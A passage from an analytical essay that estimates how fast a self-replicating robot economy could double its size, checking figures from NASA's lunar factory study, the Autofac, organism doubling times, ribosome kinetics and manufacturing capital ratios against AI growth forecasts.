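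The team also said they couldn't yet tell whether the factory could make and assemble the parts of its own laser. The mining robots needed better machine vision than anyone had in 1980, and the team expected the advances to take two or three decades. They called all their figures for the seed's components crude estimates and described the design as a proof of principle.

As a next step, the team proposed building a robot arm that would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts. The copy would then build another to prove that it could replicate too. Later versions would also make other products, then make their own parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore. Frosch left NASA when the presidency changed hands in 1981, and Freitas and Merkle report that the new leadership chose not to fund the plan. Von Tiesenhausen submitted a proposal for a further NASA study, and the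 roboticist Charles Rosen tried to interest the National Science Foundation, but neither succeeded.

### Later designs for space industry

Designers of space factories have usually settled for less than full closure. The Space Studies Institute, founded by the physicist Gerard O'Neill to promote space settlement, held workshops on lunar industry around the time of the NASA study. Its plant designs ranged from 15 to 107 tonnes and had a doubling time of 90 days, about eight times faster than NASA's seed in calendar time. But the plants were only partly automated and could not make all of their own parts. Designs from that period typically called for importing 4–10% of the weight, including electronics, bearings and precision instruments. A factory that doesn't make its hardest parts has fewer machines to copy, so the 90-day figure is not evidence that a complete factory could double that fast.

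In 2013, Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed sending crude equipment to the Moon and improving it over several generations. People on Earth would operate the first machines remotely, and later machines would gradually become autonomous. Over about 20 years, 12 tonnes of equipment landed in stages would grow to 156 tonnes, which is 3.7 doublings, or one every five and a half years. In a faster version, 41 tonnes of deliveries would grow to 40,000 tonnes, doubling about every two years. Both doubling times are rough averages because the deliveries are spread out.

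Shubov's *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) drops the goal of autonomy for the foreseeable future. Astronauts would run the factory on Mercury, on Mars or in the asteroid belt, while operators on Earth would control one on the Moon. The most complicated machinery would still come from Earth. Shubov gives neither a seed mass nor a doubling time, though he says a factory doubling in under a year could become a large colony within two decades. He expects several million tonnes of structures and machinery after 10 to 12 doublings, which implies a seed of very roughly a thousand tonnes.

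The number of astronauts in Shubov's plan almost doubles each time the factory doubles, and reaches tens of thousands. Labour therefore limits growth much as it does on Earth, so the factory isn't a robot economy in the sense that forecasters of advanced AI mean.

| Design | Seed mass | Doubling time | Imports | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Studies Institute, about 1980 | 15–107 tonnes | 90 days | Parts that are hard to make, such as electronics and bearings | Partly automated |
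| NASA lunar seed, 1980 | 100 tonnes | One working year, or two calendar years (assumed) | None | None required; remote control possible |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2013 | 12 tonnes in stages, or 41 | About 5.5 years, or 2 (averages) | A shrinking share | Remote operators at first |
| Shubov, 2021 | Not stated; about 1,000 tonnes implied | Not stated | The most complicated machinery | A crew that grows almost as fast as the factory |

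Shubov also calculates how long machines take to produce their own weight in products. A 25-tonne machine for making thin steel pipe needs two days, and machines for making nuts need 10 to 26 days. For the whole sequence from metal ingot to finished product, which takes about five machines, he estimates 12 to 20 days. These figures leave out mining, smelting and power, and they don't measure how long it would take to build another machine. Shubov thinks that designing a full system to shape metal and assemble machines could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years.

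### The Autofac

A machine shop on Earth avoids much of the chemistry because it can buy its metal. In an appendix to the NASA study (Freitas and Gilbreath), the engineer W. E. Bradley recalled a NASA adviser asking why nobody simply programmed a lathe to make another lathe. Bradley answered that a lathe also needs a motor, a tool grinder and a supply of cutting tools. A whole workshop comes closer to being able to copy itself. Bradley had visited a company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, that had a machine shop, a foundry, a woodworking shop and a tool-maintenance shop. He thought that, with human help, everything except perhaps the foundry could duplicate itself. He suggested that mobile robots could replace the workers. The shop could make most of the robots' parts, but the computer chips would have to come from outside.

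In 2024 the engineer Carl Feynman proposed a miniature version, the Autofac, and estimated how fast it would copy itself. It is a metal shed about a metre on each side, weighing 50 kilograms and containing robot arms and machine tools at a fifth of their usual size. AI software in a distant data centre runs it. For each copy, someone feeds in about 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other supplies. The estimate has four steps:

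1. Take the price of the machines in an ordinary machine shop, subtract the cost of the steel, and treat the rest as wages. A machinist would need about a year to build another shop. A professional machinist whom Feynman asked thought this was reasonable.
2. Divide by four, because the Autofac works around the clock.
3. Multiply by two, because robot arms are clumsier than people.
4. Divide by five, because the machines are a fifth of the size.

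One year × 1/4 × 2 × 1/5 is a tenth of a year, or just over five weeks.

The last step relies on a general rule that smaller machines can process their own mass of material faster. Suppose that a cutting tool moves through metal at the same speed in a large shop and in one a fifth as long, wide and high. In the small shop, the cut is a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, so the tool removes metal at 1/25 of the rate. But the small shop's machines contain only 1/125 as much metal, so the tool removes as much metal as they contain in a fifth of the time. A robot arm also finishes each movement in a fifth of the time, because it moves parts at the same speed over a fifth of the distance. The rule assumes that errors shrink in proportion. If two parts of the full-size machine must fit to within a twentieth of a millimetre, those of the small one must fit to within a hundredth.

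Some processes do not follow the rule. Small electric motors weigh more per watt. Small ovens lose heat faster because they have more surface for their volume. Feynman guessed that the smallest sensible batch of molten steel is about a cubic metre, enough for a hundred Autofacs. Chemical reactions don't speed up in a smaller container, so the kind of plaster used in NASA's casting robot takes six to eight minutes to set in a mould of any size. The smallest practical version of NASA's acid plant weighs about a tonne, as much as 20 Autofacs. A machine that starts from ore therefore cannot be as small as the Autofac, which can be that small only because other people smelt its steel.

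The five-week estimate covers only machining and assembly. Leaving out steelmaking overstates the growth rate, just as counting only assembly does in von Neumann's kind of economy. The labour estimate in the first step could also be too high or too low. Treating the whole price of a machine tool except the steel as wages overstates the labour, because the price also includes transport, marketing and profit. But manufacturers make screws and bearings on specialised equipment, and a general workshop would probably take longer. Feynman included small machines for several of these jobs and accepted that any he had forgotten would lengthen the estimate.

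At five weeks per doubling, one Autofac becomes about a thousand in a year and a billion in three years. Feynman planned for later Autofacs to build windmills and a steel mill, so that each copy would need only a one-kilogram package of electronics and other special materials. A billion packages weigh a million tonnes, and half of those packages would have to arrive during the last five weeks. Each Autofac uses 3 kilowatts, so a billion would need 3 terawatts, a little less than the world's present electricity generation.

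Other engineers objected that modern shops cut steel with hard carbide tools, which are expensive and wear out. Feynman proposed using an older kind of hardened steel tool, which the Autofac could soften, reshape and harden again. But those tools need uncommon metals and cut more slowly. Motors also need their own special steels and possibly magnets. More broadly, the engineers argued that specialists chose today's materials and methods because they work better, so a simplified workshop loses efficiency with every substitution. Feynman accepted some loss because he was trying to minimise copying time, but the Autofac's products still have to be worth more than its inputs.

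Another worry was that small errors would build up from one generation to the next. Between about 1750 and 1840, toolmakers worked out how to make precise tools with less precise ones, and the Autofac would have to apply their methods in every generation to prevent this.

The objection about control came from one engineer's experience at a company that had spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining fully. Its machines often ran untouched for six hours or more, but people still had to replace worn cutting edges and clear away tangled metal shavings, for example. Better AI could plausibly remove this obstacle, but it would help less with the minimum size of a steel furnace or the need for a chip factory.

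### Machines that have copied themselves

People have built machines that copy themselves, but only from ready-made parts. In the late 1950s, Homer Jacobson did it with model railway cars and Lionel Penrose with shaped blocks that hooked together when shaken. In 2005, a team at Cornell University led by Hod Lipson built a robot from four motorised cubes. It assembled a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes, using cubes that the team supplied complete with motors and electronics.

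In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would help make other robots, with about 100 staff instead of the thousand or more that an ordinary factory would need. Freitas and Gilbreath called this a giant first step, but noted that such a plant could copy itself only if it made all its own machines and components. According to Shubov, nobody had built a self-replicating factory by 2021.

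The best-known attempt to make a machine that manufactures its own parts is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath. Early versions printed about half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. The printed parts were plastic brackets and fittings, while the motors, metal rods and circuit boards came from shops. Bowyer and his colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 of the machines after two and a half years. Starting from one, that is a doubling every two and a half months, much faster than NASA's lunar factory, but only because RepRap relied on bought parts and on volunteers to assemble the machines.

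## How fast cells, plants and insects double, and what that shows about machines

NASA's lunar factory was never built, and RepRap needed purchased motors and human volunteers. Organisms are the only systems known to build complete copies of themselves, and some do it in minutes. Several forecasters therefore use organisms to argue that machines could eventually double far more often than once a year.

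Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that a robot economy might one day double in a few weeks, as some plants and insects do, if it had enough raw materials. They also imagine an engineered alga that ordinary sea life cannot digest, which doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Other engineered species eat it and turn it into useful products, and floating factories turn those into rockets and more floating factories. They estimate that this growth is about four orders of magnitude faster than today's economy, which is right, since the economy doubles in about twenty years, or 14,600 half-days. The plot of *AI 2027* doesn't depend on growth this fast.

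Forethought uses animals to estimate the fastest doubling time that technology could allow. It excludes bacteria as probably too simple to build up to complex machines, and instead uses fruit flies and rats, which breed fast and have brains. Fruit flies can double in days, while rats need about six weeks. Forethought needs this limit because its other method, which extrapolates the fall in robot costs as cumulative production grows a billionfold, doesn't provide one. That method gives a doubling time of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fall.

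The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse cite examples of fast biological growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A population of fruit flies doubles its total weight in under a week, duckweed (a floating plant) does so in under 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* does so in under ten minutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these examples indicate how high the peak growth rate of industry could go, though they do not predict that industry will grow this fast.

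### From offspring to doubling time

Biologists rarely watch a population double. They usually record how long females live and when they reproduce, and calculate the doubling time from two numbers. The net reproductive rate, R₀, is the average number of daughters per newborn female, including females that die before they can breed. The generation time, T, is how long the population takes to multiply by R₀. Growth at a continuous rate r multiplies the population by e^(rT) in that time, so e^(rT) = R₀, which gives:

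r = ln R₀ / T

doubling time = ln 2 / r = T × ln 2 / ln R₀

*Threshold temperatures and thermal requirements of black soldier fly Hermetia illucens*, a study of an insect that farmers raise in bulk, defines T in this way. If T instead means the average age of mothers when they reproduce, the formula is only approximate. The study finds r itself from an exact condition:

Σ e^(−r(x+1)) × lₓ × mₓ = 1

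Here x is age in days, lₓ is the share of females still alive at that age, and mₓ is the number of daughters each surviving female has on that day. The exponential term gives less weight to daughters born later, because daughters born earlier have more time to produce daughters of their own.

In one experiment, fruit flies descended from an orchard population in Washington State took 9.8 days to grow from egg to adult at 25°C. Each female produced an average of 79 daughters over nine days of laying, and the generation time was 16 days. This gives a growth rate of (ln 79)/16 = 0.273 per day and a doubling time of 0.693/0.273, or 2.5 days. The exact method gives 0.28 per day and the same doubling time to one decimal place. The population doubled in 2.3 days at 29°C and in nearly six days at 18°C. Flies in another experiment had a generation time of 21 days and a growth rate of 0.17 per day,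 so their population doubled in about four days.

Forethought estimates that fruit flies double in about one day. It assumes that an egg becomes an adult in seven days and that a female lays 100 eggs a day from the start, so a pair becomes 202 flies in eight days. That is 6.7 doublings, or one every 1.2 days. The exact method gives almost the same answer with those inputs. But 100 eggs a day is a peak rate, and females in the Washington experiment averaged fewer than 18 across all temperatures. It is fair to say that fruit flies double in "days", but one day is too short by a factor of two or more.

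The formula also shows that generation time usually matters more than the number of offspring, because the doubling time depends only on the logarithm of that number. If each fly had twice as many daughters, the doubling time would fall from 2.5 days to 2.2, whereas halving the generation time would halve it. According to *Thermal performance curves and age-stage, two-sex life table of Dermatophagoides farinae*, a female house dust mite has 34 daughters at 25°C and 26 at 30°C. Yet the population doubles faster at 30°C, in 11.6 days instead of 13.7, because the generation time falls from 70 days to 54.

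A population can double in less time than it takes to produce one individual. A fly needs almost ten days to develop, but the population doubles in two and a half days because each female starts many offspring at once. Likewise, an industry whose factories each take a year to build could double in six months if each existing factory could work on several new ones at the same time.

Flies can produce this many offspring because each one starts very small. An egg weighs about a hundredth as much as an adult, so 160 eggs weigh about 1.6 times as much as the mother. The larva then gains the rest of its mass by eating. NASA's lunar factory would have to make all 100 tonnes of its copy before the copy could do any work. A factory would gain some of the fly's advantage if it could send out a one-tonne starter kit that grew to full size on its own, but the kit would need to be able to make everything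 the full-size factory can.

### Checking the other figures

Insect populations can double in days, faster than the "sometimes just weeks" given in *AI 2027*. *Combining temperature-dependent life table data into Insect Life Cycle Model* gives a doubling time of 3.3 days at 28°C for the fall armyworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat maize. In *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table*, house fly populations from five Saudi dairies doubled in 3.7 to 5.9 days.

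Forethought's six-week doubling time for rats comes from an Indian school textbook, which gives a growth rate of 0.015 per day, or one doubling in 46 days. Breeding records in McDougall (1946) allow a rough check. Norway rats are pregnant for about 22 days and have six to eight young in an average litter, and females can first mate between 45 and 147 days old. If every female had seven young at 67 days, the earliest age these figures allow, and seven more every 22 days, and none died, the population would double in just over three weeks. Six weeks is therefore reasonable, because some rats die and many start breeding later.

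The Open University gives a more dramatic figure of 56 offspring by the time the mother is 20 weeks old. With the same timing, she could have only four litters, so each would need 14 young, twice the average. Rats have had litters that large, but a growth rate based on them would apply only to exceptional rats.

| Organism | Figure in the forecasts | Doubling time in good conditions | Conditions |
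|---|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* | Under 10 minutes | 9.8 minutes | Salted broth of brain and heart extract, 37°C |
| Fastest algae and photosynthetic bacteria | 12 hours, for an engineered alga | About 2 hours | Warm water, bright light, extra carbon dioxide |
| Duckweed | Under 48 hours | 30 hours to 4.5 days, depending on the species | Nutrient solution, constant light |
| Fruit fly | About 1 day, or under a week | 2.3–2.5 days | Prepared food, 25–29°C |
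| Norway rat | About 6 weeks | 3–7 weeks | Plenty of food; the low figure assumes no deaths |

The forecasters' figures are mostly sound, but they are for the best conditions anyone has found. *Vibrio natriegens* takes about 25 minutes to double on sugar and mineral salts. Dust mites double in 12 days at 30°C, but take 44 days at 15°C and 97 days at 35°C.

### Why small organisms reproduce faster

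Forethought expects machines to double faster as they shrink. It points out that bacteria copy themselves faster than large organisms do, and that small objects have more surface area for their weight, which lets them absorb material faster. If surface area were all that mattered, an organism with ten times the length and a thousand times the weight would take ten times as long to double.

Ecologists who compare species from microbes to mammals have found a somewhat weaker effect. Generation time and doubling time both rise with roughly the fourth root of body weight, so both are about ten times as long for an organism ten thousand times as heavy. The usual explanation is that large organisms use less energy per gram, so each gram of tissue produces new tissue more slowly.

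The rule works well for some pairs of species. A rat weighs about 300,000 times as much as a fruit fly, and the fourth root of 300,000 is about 23. Multiplying the fly's 2.5 days by 23 gives about eight weeks, close to the six or seven in the textbook. The match is partly luck, because the relationship between weight and doubling time differs somewhat between warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals. The rule fails badly for other pairs. Small size makes fast reproduction possible, but many small organisms reproduce slowly. A house fly weighs more than a thousand times as much as a dust mite, so by the rule the mite should double in less than a day, but it takes about three times as long as the fastest house flies. Some larger organisms also grow faster than the rule predicts. The armyworm weighs perhaps a hundred times as much as a fruit fly and grows almost as fast.

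Forecasters who compare factories with flies are also comparing things of very different sizes. The animal closest in weight to NASA's 100-tonne seed is the blue whale. Antarctic blue whales have increased by roughly 7% a year since whaling ended, doubling about every ten years. No organism of that size comes close to doubling its population in a year.

A robot economy would not have to grow as slowly as a whale, because a factory's machines can work in parallel. The relevant size is that of the smallest set of machines that can copy itself. For a bacterium, that set weighs about a trillionth of a gram. The Autofac's designer aimed for 50 kilograms and still had to leave out the steel mill and the chip factory. If the smallest complete set turns out to weigh thousands of tonnes, very small organisms are weak evidence of how fast it could copy itself.

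### The ribosome

In every cell, ribosomes come closest to being machines that make machines. A ribosome is a particle that reads a working copy of a gene and joins amino acids, the building blocks of protein, in the order the gene specifies. It can make any protein in the cell, including those it is made of, so it resembles the constructor in von Neumann's scheme.

The ribosome of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, contains about 55 proteins with roughly 7,400 amino acids between them. In good conditions one ribosome joins about 20 amino acids a second. It therefore needs 7,400/20 = 370 seconds, or about six minutes, to make as much protein as it contains.

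If every ribosome made nothing but ribosomal protein, their number would grow at a rate of one sixth per minute and double in 0.693 × 6, or about 4.2 minutes. No cell can do this. About two thirds of a ribosome's weight is RNA, which other enzymes have to assemble, and ribosomes have to make the protein for those enzymes too. The cell also needs proteins to take in food, produce energy, make amino acids and build its outer wall. If ribosomes spend only a fraction f of their time on ribosomal protein, the formula becomes:

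doubling time ≈ 4.2 minutes / f

*E. coli* doubles in about 20 minutes in rich broth, so f, the ribosomal share of its protein, must be about 0.21. This fits well with measurements of fast-growing cells, in which ribosomal proteins make up roughly a fifth to a quarter of total protein by weight. *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in ten minutes, which would require a share of about 42% if its ribosomes worked at the same speed.

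Food changes the growth rate largely by changing the share of time that ribosomes spend making more ribosomes. Broth contains amino acids, but on sugar and mineral salts *E. coli* has to make its own. Its ribosomes then spend more time making the enzymes for this, and the cell takes about an hour to double. The same formula gives a share of only 7%, though the true figure is somewhat higher because ribosomes work more slowly on poor food and some are idle. Von Neumann's model of an economy has the same kind of trade-off between steelmakers and assemblers. The ribosome, which does the final assembly, can copy itself in minutes, but making the rest of the cell makes the doubling time several times longer.

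*E. coli* is also an extreme case of overlapping construction. It can double in about 20 minutes, even though copying its DNA takes about 40, because it starts the next copy before the last is finished. A newborn cell therefore already contains partly copied DNA for its own offspring. A slow step need not limit growth if the system can start enough copies early.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that manufacturing with atomic precision is possible because nature already does it in the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery. The ribosome supports their argument up to a point, since it follows instructions to build precise objects from small molecules. But it uses about 20 amino acids, in water, inside a cell that delivers them ready to use, and it can't lay down a copper wire or a sheet of silicon. The ribosome shows that a general-purpose constructor can copy its own parts in minutes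 when its products are all chains of the same few units.

### An ocean of algae

The alga in *AI 2027* is the most extreme of these examples. The oceans cover 361 million square kilometres, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ square micrometres. If the first cell covers one square micrometre, its descendants would cover the oceans after about 88 doublings, since 2⁸⁸ is about 3.1 × 10²⁶. At two doublings a day, that takes about 44 days, more than two weeks less than the two months Kokotajlo and colleagues give. The size of the first cell makes little difference, because a cell with a hundred times the area would save only about three days.

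The doubling calculation leaves out the difficulty of spreading the cells across the ocean. At day 43.5 half of the ocean is still empty, and the algae must fill it in the next 12 hours. A patch spreading from one point would have to travel 10,000 kilometres in 44 days, an average of 2.6 metres a second, faster than almost any ocean current. Ships or aircraft could solve this by starting a million patches at once, which would also save 20 doublings, or ten days.

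A layer one cell thick would not be much use, though. It would weigh about a gram per square metre, mostly water, and over the whole ocean it would contain far less carbon than the billion or so tonnes in the algae already there. Even this thin layer would need about 0.03 grams of nitrogen per square metre, as much as the nitrate in the top 20 metres or more of the clearest tropical water.

A mat worth harvesting might contain 100 grams of dry matter per square metre. That would take about 9 grams of nitrogen per square metre, or 3.2 billion tonnes in all, which is about 20 years of the world's ammonia production. Deep water holds plenty of nitrate, but supplying each square metre of mat would mean pumping up about 20 cubic metres of water. Some microbes can take nitrogen from the air instead, but this uses a lot of energy, and the algae would still need phosphorus and iron.

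Light sets a firmer limit. Averaged over day and night, about 180 watts of sunlight reach a square metre of ocean. Algae that store 3% of it, a good rate for a large outdoor pond, gain about 0.47 megajoules a day. Dry algae contain about 20 megajoules per kilogram, so this energy makes about 23 grams a day, or 12 grams in 12 hours. The algae can double twice a day only until they reach about 12 grams of dry matter per square metre, roughly five doublings beyond the one-cell film. After that, production stays at about 23 grams a day however many cells there are, and a 100-gram mat needs more than four days to double.

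Even so, at 23 grams per square metre per day, the oceans would yield about 8 billion tonnes of dry matter a day, more than four times the world's yearly steel production. In about seven months, the algae would use as much carbon as the atmosphere contains. An organism could spread over the ocean within months and produce a great deal, as in the example, but it would stop doubling twice a day almost as soon as it covered the surface.

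Ocean algae show that a population can reproduce quickly without growing. In Edge's *Church Speaks*, the geneticist George Church says that photosynthetic bacteria take up about 15% of the atmosphere's carbon dioxide every year. That is probably too high, because most estimates for all ocean plankton are about 50 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or nearer 6%. Even the lower figure means that the algae replace themselves about once a week. Their total weight hardly changes from year to year because animals eat them and viruses kill them about as fast as they grow, although an indigestible alga would escape the animals, at least for a while.

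The proposal also includes floating factories that make rockets and creatures that eat the algae. The example gives no doubling time for the factories. If the algae need the factories to keep spreading, for instance because the factories pump up nutrients, the whole system can grow only as fast as the factories do.

### Food, materials and electricity

Laboratory organisms usually live on food that something else has made, much as a factory may rely on imported parts. The orchard flies ate cornmeal, molasses and yeast, which supplied amino acids and fats that a fly cannot make. A maize plant takes about 110 days to turn one kernel into roughly 500, which is one doubling every 12 days. If the flies had to live on maize, and the maize harvest had to grow with them, they could double only every 12 days. Duckweed and algae are better examples of a closed system because they need only light, water,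 carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. Even so, duckweed's doubling times were measured in a solution with all the minerals it could use.

Organisms also need materials that are easier to obtain than those industry uses. Oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen make up about 96% of the human body, and air and water contain all four. NASA's lunar factory needed 18 elements, even after its designers had removed everything they could. Cells take in their raw materials as dissolved molecules and do their chemistry in water, usually below 40°C, so they don't need furnaces. Steel melts at about 1,500°C. But cells don't make steel beams, copper cables or strong magnets. Designers could copy biology by making more things from carbon compounds, but a robot economy that still needed metal would have to double its mines and smelters too.

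Fast growth in nature is also brief. An *E. coli* cell that kept doubling every 20 minutes would have descendants weighing as much as the Earth in less than two days. In a flask, the food runs out after about 20 doublings. The historian Michelle Murphy describes three photographs in a 1930 book by the biologist Raymond Pearl that show fruit flies in a bottle. A few flies with plenty of food become many, and then so many that deaths rise, births fall and growth collapses. Growth can also stop before the food runs out. In the 1940s the ecologist John Calhoun kept rats in a quarter-acre pen with ample food and no predators. The pen could have held 5,000 rats with as much floor space each as in a laboratory cage, but the population levelled off at about 150.

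A robot economy could grow very large even if its fast growth were brief, because it wouldn't need many doublings. Everything people have built weighs roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes, and a 100-tonne seed would match that after about 33 doublings. Bacteria in a flask can go through most of that many doublings in a single burst, but only because someone filled the flask with food beforehand. A robot economy might also start with a stock of resources, such as scrap, spare power stations and the output of human mines, and it would slow down when it had used them up.

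Fast-growing organisms, however, make very little that an economy needs. Algae supply no electricity to machines and build nothing large or rigid. Trees build large structures, but they take years. Forethought admits that fruit flies are weak and that nobody can program one, because a fly's brain cannot run general code. In von Neumann's terms, a fly can build only flies. Forethought suggests that fast-copying machines might have something like instincts that make them stop multiplying at some point and start building larger machines, or that they might take instructions from AI systems.

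Small machines that needed only sunlight and common materials could double without larger machines. The larger machines would then be products, and the time needed to build them would not affect the doubling time of the small ones. If the small machines depended on power lines, refineries or chip factories, the larger machines would have to double too.

### How much the replies add

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that growth estimates based on biology could easily be too low for machines. An organism has to carry everything it needs to copy itself, whereas an economy can divide the work between specialised factories and ship parts between them. Car plants show the advantage of specialisation, but a cell also gains a lot from being self-contained. A protein drifts from one end of a bacterium to the other in a fraction of a second, while a part may spend days travelling between factories. Those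 days hardly matter to an industry that doubles every year, but they could take up much of the available time if it doubled every week.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that engineers can plan ahead, accepting slower growth now to build infrastructure that allows faster growth later, while evolution cannot. This is a good reason to think that organisms have not reached the physical limit, though it doesn't show how far engineers could surpass them. They also argue that industry would face none of the predators, diseases, rivals and food shortages that usually hold back populations. That is mostly true, but the doubling times they quote come from laboratories where those problems are already absent, so their absence is no reason to expect industry to double faster than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse do mention one disadvantage for industry, which is that it needs planning permission.

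Forethought answers the objection that fast replicators are simple by pointing out that fruit flies have brains and still double in days. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, so an organism can build a fairly elaborate control system and still reproduce quickly. But the brain's role in reproduction is to help the parent find food and a mate, while cells assemble the offspring by the same chemistry as in organisms without brains. The intelligence controlling a robot economy could also run in a distant data centre. Whether a replicator has a brain therefore seems less important than whether it can make motors, chips and furnaces, and fruit flies are no better at making these than bacteria are.

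### Possibility, limit or forecast

Biology proves that some physical systems can build complete copies of themselves in days, or even hours, from simple materials and sunlight. Duckweed, for example, shows that self-copying is not inherently slow. But these organisms are made of proteins and other carbon compounds, grow in water, and produce little besides more of themselves. No organism makes steel or computer chips, so biology does not prove that a system that also has to make those could copy itself as quickly.

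The animal examples cannot justify Forethought's use of days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could double. An upper bound requires a reason why nothing could double faster, and bacteria already do. The ribosome calculation does give such a bound, but only for cells, because a cell cannot double faster than its ribosomes can. The equivalent for a factory would be the time its own machines need to produce their replacements.

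Biology is even weaker as a forecast, because the answer depends almost entirely on which organism the forecaster picks. A forecaster who requires only that the organism copy itself can pick *Vibrio natriegens*, which doubles in ten minutes. Requiring a brain gives a doubling time of days or weeks, and requiring a body as heavy as NASA's factory gives ten years. The longest of these times is about half a million times the shortest, and the comparison doesn't show which organism a factory would resemble.

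## How long a factory or a robot takes to pay for a copy of itself

Some forecasters use payback time to estimate how quickly machines could produce their own replacements. Payback time is how long a machine, factory or sector takes to produce output equal to what it took to build. Forecasters have measured this output by weight, market value and the wages of the workers a robot would replace. Their unadjusted estimates range from about five months to two years.

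A factory's payback time only approximates its doubling time. If a factory pays for itself in two years and reinvests everything at once, its continuous growth rate is 1/2 per year and its doubling time is 0.693 × 2, or about 1.4 years, because the new machines also help to build more. The construction lag, meaning the delay before new capital starts to produce, lengthens the doubling time. A one-year lag raises it to almost exactly two years. Forecasters usually ignore both effects and treat the payback time as the doubling time, which works well if new machines take about half as long to build as to pay for themselves.

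### A car factory's weight in cars

Kokotajlo and colleagues do the calculation by weight in a footnote. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor, or about 0.13 tons per square foot. Tesla's factory in Shanghai has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 593,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in a little under five months. They claim only that it takes less than a year. They expect a low factory to weigh less per square foot than a skyscraper, which would shorten the time.

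The arithmetic is correct, but the Shanghai plant makes cars, not the things needed for another factory, such as the presses that stamp its body panels, the robots that weld them or the concrete they stand on. It also buys steel, aluminium, glass, tyres and chips, so others have already mined, smelted and shaped much of the 1.5 million tons before it arrives. The measure counts all of that weight as the plant's output, so even a busy freight terminal, which makes nothing, would score highly.

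A fairer comparison would include the weight of the mines, steelworks, chip factories and power stations that supply the car plant. If they weighed nine times as much as the plant (a made-up figure), the whole system would take four years to produce its own weight in cars, and a copy of the system would also need new mines, steelworks and other facilities that the system doesn't make.

Measuring by weight also counts a ton that is easy to make the same as a ton that is hard to make. A kilogram of concrete costs roughly ten cents, a kilogram of car about $20, and a kilogram of the most advanced chip-making machines more than $1,000. Most of a factory's weight is in its building, which is probably the easiest part to copy.

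### Manufacturing's capital and value added

Market value deals with this problem better, because things that are hard to make usually cost more. Forethought divides the value of a factory's physical capital by the value it adds in a year. Value added is the value of a factory's output minus the cost of the materials, parts and services it buys, so a car plant's value added excludes the steel made by its suppliers. A factory with $1 billion of capital takes one year to produce its own value if it adds $1 billion a year, and two years if it adds $500 million a year.

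For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Both figures should be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts value added at $2,684.5 billion, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a data service's copy of the official accounts, puts capital at $5,464.2 billion, which gives a ratio of 2.04 years. Forethought's summary table also has the fraction upside down. Value added divided by capital is 0.49, which is an annual growth rate, not a doubling time. Neither error changes the answer, because the unit error affects both figures equally and the main calculation correctly divides capital by value added.

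The same accounts give very different ratios for other sectors:

| US sector, 2023 | Capital | Value added | Capital divided by value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | $5.68 trillion | $2.84 trillion | 2.0 years |
| Durable goods, such as machines and cars | $2.75 trillion | $1.51 trillion | 1.8 years |
| Nondurable goods, such as food, fuel and chemicals | $2.93 trillion | $1.33 trillion | 2.2 years |
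| Mining, including oil and gas | $2.08 trillion | $0.41 trillion | 5.0 years |
| Construction | $0.49 trillion | $1.22 trillion | 0.4 years |

Builders could not double the country's cranes and diggers in five months, even though construction appears to pay for itself in that time. The payback time is short because people do most of the work, and people do not count as capital. Manufacturing has the same problem to a lesser degree. Forethought thinks labour is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. In a robot economy, the robots that did this work would count as capital.

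This correction is fairly small if robots are cheap. American manufacturers employ about 13 million people. Replacing each with a $100,000 robot would add $1.3 trillion of capital and raise the 2022 ratio from 2.0 years to 2.5. If one robot could do the work of six people, the ratio would rise only to 2.1. Forethought argues that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of labour. That may be true of plants that now run a single shift, but refineries, steelworks and large chemical plants mostly run around the clock already.

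Wear also lengthens the payback time, because some of the value added goes to replacing worn-out equipment. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the remaining output would take 2.6 years to match the capital stock.

Research spending has the opposite effect. American statisticians count research as an investment, and the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* includes intellectual property, so the $5.5 trillion is probably not all machines and buildings. Manufacturers invested about $322 billion in research in 2022, at 2017 prices, according to the Bureau's *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. If research loses about a sixth of its value each year, spending at that rate would support a stock of somewhat under $2 trillion. A factory can be copied without repeating the research behind it, so research should be removed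 from both capital and value added, which gives a ratio of very roughly a year and a half.

The larger omission is that manufacturing can't copy itself without other sectors. Factories need power stations, buildings, and ore and fuel from mines, which take five years to produce value equal to their own. Forecasters can include the whole supply chain by using national input-output tables. The calculation also assumes that plants producing food, medicines and fuel, which account for much of manufacturing's value added, could make machines instead.

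Forethought lowers its estimate from two years to "roughly 1 year or less" by assuming that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive. It estimates that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Multiplying the two gains would give a factor of about six, which Forethought considers too aggressive. The reduction from two years to one is mostly a judgement about AI, because a fully automated factory has no human workers to improve and the gap between firms doesn't measure output per machine. A better manager can keep a press from standing idle, but probably can't triple the output of a blast furnace that already runs all day.

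### A humanoid robot's wages

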